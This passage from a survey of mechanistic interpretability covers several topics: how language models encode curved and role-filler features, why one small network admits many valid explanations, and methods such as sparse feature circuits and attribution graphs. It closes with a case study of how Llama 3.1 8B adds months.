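Some features need more than one direction. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which the survey counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. If Monday is at (1, 0), Wednesday is two sevenths of the way round, at (−0.22, 0.97). Copying both coordinates from Wednesday into Monday changes the day to Wednesday, but copying only the first gives (−0.22, 0), a point near the centre that represents no day. A linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle, so this example doesn't show that researchers need nonlinear maps.

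A curved feature can also make steering fail where swapping succeeds. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. On a simplified helix that makes one turn every ten numbers, 0 lies at (0, 1, 0), 5 at (5, −1, 0) and 10 at (10, 1, 0). The step from 0 to 5 is (5, −2, 0). Adding the same step to 5 gives (10, −3, 0), which is far from the point for 10. Swapping in all three coordinates from another number always gives a point on the curve.

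Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a code that linear maps cannot separate. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, a scheme the researchers compared to the layers of an onion. For example, if A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the second symbol has a tenth of the strength of the first, then B in second place is stored as (0, 0.1).

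| Sequence | Activations | First neuron minus second |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The two neurons' values always add up to 1.1, so the four sequences differ only along one line, and swapping the value along that line transfers both symbols at once. No subspace carries the second symbol alone, but a nonlinear function can still separate the two. The sign of the value in the last column gives the first symbol. Subtracting 1 if that value is positive, or −1 if it is negative, leaves a remainder whose sign gives the second symbol.

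Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code like this in a pretrained large language model. Sometimes a researcher needs a different variable rather than a more flexible map, as in a case they mention that looked nonlinear at first. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the board from a model trained on games of Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work if they are trained to detect whether a piece belongs to the current player instead of whether it is black or white.

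### Features built from a role and a filler

Language raises another difficulty for the idea of one direction per feature. If a model represented a sentence by adding up vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models avoid this by combining each word (the filler) with its position in the sentence (the role). The proposed formula is

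representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here f is a filler vector, r is a role vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other to form a grid. W and b turn the sum of these grids into an ordinary activation vector. Let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). If we leave out the verb and let rows stand for fillers and columns for roles, "cats chase dogs" puts a 1 in the top left and bottom right corners, while "dogs chase cats" puts a 1 in the other two. The first column shows which word is the subject.

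McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the representations of small networks and seven large language models. When they replaced a network's representations with the formula's output, the network's behaviour remained largely unchanged. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the object's role, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit is better evidence that the model uses this structure, because the formula predicts a specific change in behaviour.

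For 10,000 words and 10 roles, the formula needs only 10,010 vectors. A sceptic could instead describe the same representations as a sum of separate features such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but this would take 100,000 independent features. The formula also worked for new combinations. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and could then use it for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the features were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect this.

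A linear operation can still separate the roles, and the separation is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent. So this structure also gives no reason to abandon linear maps, but it does suggest looking for one subspace per role instead of one direction for each combination of word and role.

Linear maps that can select several dimensions are therefore a reasonable default for language models. If these maps fail to find a variable, the model may still use that variable in another form. In their later work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues recommend trying more flexible maps in that case, as long as researchers check for false pathways.

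### Many explanations of one small network

Settling on a class of maps would not guarantee a single explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, that may not show where the network represents each variable. Several explanations can fit even when researchers use no flexible map.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit.

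They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which makes 45,543 interpretations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms instead and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

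Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also examined the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in that small part.

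The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may contain two copies of a computation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. Showing that a circuit works alone also does not show that the whole network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for any components an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account.

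### One true decomposition, or several

Some researchers hope that better criteria will eventually identify a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", the idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough.

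The best argument for this realist view comes from generalisation. A network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and it did so through one particular set of weights. Descriptions that look equally good on a narrow test should give different predictions for new inputs, further training or edits to the network. The result with several logic gates is encouraging because a network with more tasks had fewer valid explanations, and a language model has far more tasks than computing four gates.

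But matching the activations doesn't pick out a unique set of units. We can describe the invented network using g and n or using g and g × n. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, and we can translate either into the other without losing anything. The realist therefore needs a further reason to prefer n, such as the next layer reading n directly. That is a good reason in this case, but it is harder to apply when later layers read many overlapping combinations.

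Williams and colleagues reject the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without deciding which level is the real one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and explain it by the opening of ion channels in another. Similarly, one decomposition of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders need not be a fault, because the general and specific features can serve different purposes.

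Pluralism explains why useful descriptions can differ, but it doesn't make conflicting predictions compatible. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the purpose and the standard of explanation, and still found conflicts. If two accounts disagree about what happens when a researcher overwrites a certain neuron, at least one is wrong, whatever its purpose. If they agree about every possible intervention, researchers can reasonably choose whichever is more convenient. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion differently but predict the same results.

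*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that some comparisons between networks are possible without first finding the right decomposition. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm and measured how similar the networks' activations were, allowing for linear transformations. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

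Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Both sides of the debate can draw on this work. Sun and Toneva found that "the same algorithm" has no workable definition until someone chooses a level of detail, as a pluralist would expect. Once they had chosen one, however, they could measure whether two networks worked alike. For the language models, the method needed circuits that other researchers had already identified. A linear measure of similarity could also miss a shared algorithm if one network stored its variables nonlinearly.

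## From single features to circuits, and features reused across tasks

Suppose an interchange intervention shows that the plural feature controls the verb in "The queens that the king admires sleep". We still don't know how the grammatical number of "queens" reaches the verb when the singular noun "king" comes between them. To explain this, we need to know which earlier parts of the network set the feature, which later parts use it and which other features it works with. A circuit is a hypothesis about these connections. It predicts, for example, which later features should change when an earlier one does.

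### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for such circuits in two open language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They first used SAEs to rewrite each activation vector as dictionary entries plus an error term, the part the SAE failed to rebuild. Keeping the error term left the model's output unchanged. They then treated each entry and each error term as a possible node in a circuit.

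Swapping the value of every node in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each swap's effect on the choice of verb by multiplying the gradient by the change in the node's value, as Guo and colleagues did for single SAE entries. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. The estimate can fail when the output doesn't change linearly between the two values. Suppose a feature has a value *a* of 0 on the base and 4 on the source, and the output is ReLU(*a* − 2). The swap raises the output by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 1 at five of the points and 0 at the rest, so the estimate becomes 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is correct.

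They kept the nodes whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold and chose the connections between them in a similar way. To test whether a circuit suffices for the behaviour, they held every node outside it at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's average preference for the right verb, C is the circuit, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the averaged model 1, the faithfulness is 3/4. To test whether the circuit is needed, they removed it and calculated the same score for the rest of the model, which should then be close to zero.

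About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour on new sentences. When the circuits were built from neurons instead of SAE entries, accounting for half of the behaviour took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing only a few nodes from the SAE circuits eliminated the models' ability to do the task.

The comparison favors the SAE circuits, because an error term counts as one node even though it can contain a whole layer's unexplained activity. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the models. Shi and colleagues point out that the interpretable part of the circuit depends on this unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues also tested only the later two-thirds of each circuit, since early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

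The circuits for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have" were made small enough to label by hand. In both Pythia and Gemma, some features detect the number of the main noun and promote matching verbs directly. A second route carries the number to the position just before the verb, using features that detect the end of the clause "that the teacher sees". This only partly answers the question about the queens and the king. The labelled circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of 0.21.

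The features were also useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. They then removed the features that people judged irrelevant to the task, and the classifier performed better on texts where gender no longer reliably predicted the profession.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score and still be the wrong one. Researchers calculate the score with everything outside the circuit set to artificial values, and a circuit may score well because it happens to suit those values. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds cases in which the higher-scoring circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well on new prompts.

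### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method at Anthropic that traces the computation behind a single output. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly features and whose edges show how much each one contributes to the next. The method has five steps:

1. Put a cross-layer transcoder in place of the model's MLPs, which gives a replacement model. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
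2. Run the original model on one prompt. Add error terms to the replacement so that it reproduces every activation, and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values from this run.
3. Multiply each feature's activation by the strength of its connection to a later feature. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3.
4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
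5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Freezing attention makes the third step exact. Nothing nonlinear is then left between one feature and the next, so the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

Without error terms, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original only about half the time. The test was fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. With error terms, the replacement always matches the original on the chosen prompt, but the error terms are defined to guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

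Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by a fifth. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand.

One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes "36+59=". Some features track the final digits and others the approximate size of the numbers. A "lookup table" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Less precise features indicate that the answer is around 92, and the two kinds of feature together produce 95.

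A simple argument shows why an intermediate step is needed. If a feature adds up separate inputs from the two numbers and activates when the total is positive, its totals must satisfy

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive totals for both pairs on the left. At least one total on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also activate for a sum of 4 or 6. Lookup features avoid this by detecting particular pairs of digits first.

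Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the final-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the final digit we would expect from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for a precise account of either.

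The graphs leave out some of the most important steps in other tasks. They show what information attention moved but not why attention moved it there. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features, although a behaviour may depend on one feature keeping another inactive.

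### Matching outputs and matching interventions

The original model and its replacement can agree on an output for different reasons. To compare their mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and measured the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The effects differed more in later layers, and their sizes diverged more than their directions.

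Individual graphs did better on a narrower test. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This is encouraging, but the test method nearly guarantees some of the direct effects, because holding attention fixed makes the connection between the features linear and known. The more informative prediction is that changing feature A will change B, and that B will in turn change C.

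Other groups have since applied the method more widely. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, describes two independent software libraries for making these graphs on open models. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. The generator still produced qualitatively the same images with all 32 of its MLPs replaced and no error terms.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 600-million-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens in the test prompts. It concludes that the quality of the replacement can't explain why one kind of circuit was missing at that size. This doesn't follow, because a replacement can match nearly every output and still omit a step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that matching outputs supports conclusions only about differences that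 show up in behaviour.

Cross-layer transcoders are especially likely to omit steps. Suppose a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first activating "Texas" and then "Austin". In a cross-layer transcoder, one "Dallas" feature could write both "Texas" and "Austin" directly. The output would be the same, but the graph would show no step from "Texas" to "Austin". If a researcher changed "Texas" to "California", the original model would output "Sacramento", while the replacement model would still output "Austin".

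*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of failure in a small logical network whose true computation is known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of single-step circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in their own work. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Shorter chains are easier to read, but a researcher can't tell from the graph whether the missing steps only repeated earlier ones.

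One proposed remedy is Jacobian matching. The Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and training would penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), this should discourage transcoders from learning shortcuts that give the right outputs. Jacobian matching compares only the effects of small changes, so larger interventions would still need separate tests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats agreement under matching interventions as the claim to be tested, and notes that this claim depends on the interventions chosen. A replacement may respond correctly to mild swaps but fail when researchers swap half of its coordinates.

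### How Llama adds months

The months of the year lie on a circle in language models' activations, as an earlier section described. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then turning 14 into February. It does not move six places round the circle, as the arrangement of the months might suggest.

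Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 per cent of questions when it was higher. Passing December should make no difference if the model adds by moving around a circle of months, so these mistakes were a first hint that it used another method.

To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used DAS at the last token of the question. They looked for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93 per cent of cases, and swapping the number of months did so in 98 per cent. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the answer could now be swapped with 85 per cent accuracy. The results were similar for days of the week, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain addition, though the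 two inputs were harder to separate for plain addition.

The circle of months was present at the word "August" throughout the model. But at the last token, probes could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP in layer 18 had combined the inputs. This counts against the circle hypothesis, though interventions provide stronger evidence.

Feucht and colleagues next swapped activations between tasks. "One month after August" and "nine months after December" both give September, but the sums differ: 1 + 8 = 9 and 9 + 12 = 21. If layer 18 stored only a position on the calendar, transferring its activations from either prompt into one such as "3+5=" should have the same effect. If it stored the sum, the model should answer 9 with activations from the first prompt and 21 with those from the second.

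The results supported the second prediction. On the questions about months, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of swaps, and it never answered with a month. This figure includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The model may make this error because sums of months never require it to represent the hundreds. Even when Llama had answered a question about months incorrectly, the swap produced the right sum 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the mistake probably arose later, when the model converted the sum into a month.

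Swaps in the other direction also worked. Transferring the state from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". For months, such swaps were about as accurate as the model normally is, and for all three calendar and clock tasks accuracy reached at least 40 per cent. DAS had learned its subspaces for each task separately, so it could not have fitted them to swaps between tasks. A false pathway found for one task would be unlikely to give the right answers in another.

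To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues selected 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total) that write strongly to the subspace for the sum in plain addition. The table shows the model's accuracy after they set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. For the calendar and clock tasks, it covers questions that add at most one full cycle.

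| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing thousands of others. But accuracy stayed well above chance, so some other part of the model must also contribute. When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors in plain addition involved large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons needed to add them.

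The neurons form groups that track the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a sum of 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number and the group with period 5 indicates a remainder of 4. Several neurons in a group together indicate the sum's position on a circle. The periods fit the decimal system rather than the 12 months of a year or the 7 days of a week. Zeroing just the two neurons for odd and even sums shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

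Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of its input, which may be why it can combine numbers in a single layer. The position of a sum on a circle depends on products, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. The argument about lookup features in Haiku assumes that a feature only adds its inputs, so it doesn't apply to these neurons. The two methods may also be describing similar computations in different terms. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their addition features resemble the periodic ones, and that transcoder features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

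Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Directions that probes had learned from plain addition could steer the answers about months, hours and weekdays, but only at ten times their natural strength, and the effect varied between prompts. The weekday swaps fitted the hypothesis only after Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5, a numbering they chose after seeing the results. They didn't investigate how the model turns a sum into a month. They studied one model, and only on questions about moving forward in time.

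### One function in several tasks, or several functions

Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes it as active when the model calculates the years of citations and fills in values in a spreadsheet. The feature has a single function if each case requires adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, although a researcher who saw only a list of these texts might call it polysemantic. For example, if a journal's first volume appeared in 1960 and it publishes one volume a year, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

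Removing the feature can't show whether arithmetic and citations rely on the same addition, because removal would also harm both tasks if the feature had an unrelated function in each. A swap between tasks is more informative, provided that the researcher states the function first and uses it to predict the new output. If both tasks do rely on the same addition, replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 6 and 8 should change the year from 1995 to 1994. If the feature merely helps the model recognise bibliographies, there is no reason to expect this particular change.

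The researcher should also check what activates the feature in each task. If volume 36 is changed to volume 37, the text is still a citation but the number no longer ends in 6, so a feature for adding 6 and 9 should switch off. Ameisen and colleagues found that this kind of check matters even in arithmetic. From examples of text alone, they had concluded that a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually a lookup feature for 6 and 9. Testing the feature on 7 + 8, whose sum also ends in 5, distinguishes the two.

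The Llama study provides both kinds of evidence. The neurons respond similarly to corresponding inputs across tasks, such as seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, and the swaps show that later layers can use a sum from one task in another. In Michael Anderson's terms for brain areas, addition is the working, and calculations with months, hours and weekdays are its uses. The study doesn't rule out unrelated functions for the 28 neurons, because all four tasks involve addition and it didn't test the neurons on general text.

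A failed swap is harder to interpret, because two tasks can share a computation but number their inputs differently. If Feucht and colleagues had insisted on counting Monday as 1, the weekday swaps would have seemed to show that Llama uses a separate mechanism for weekdays, but the neuron removals suggest that it doesn't. Before concluding that a feature has several functions, a researcher should look for a simple translation between the tasks and test it on examples that weren't used to choose it.
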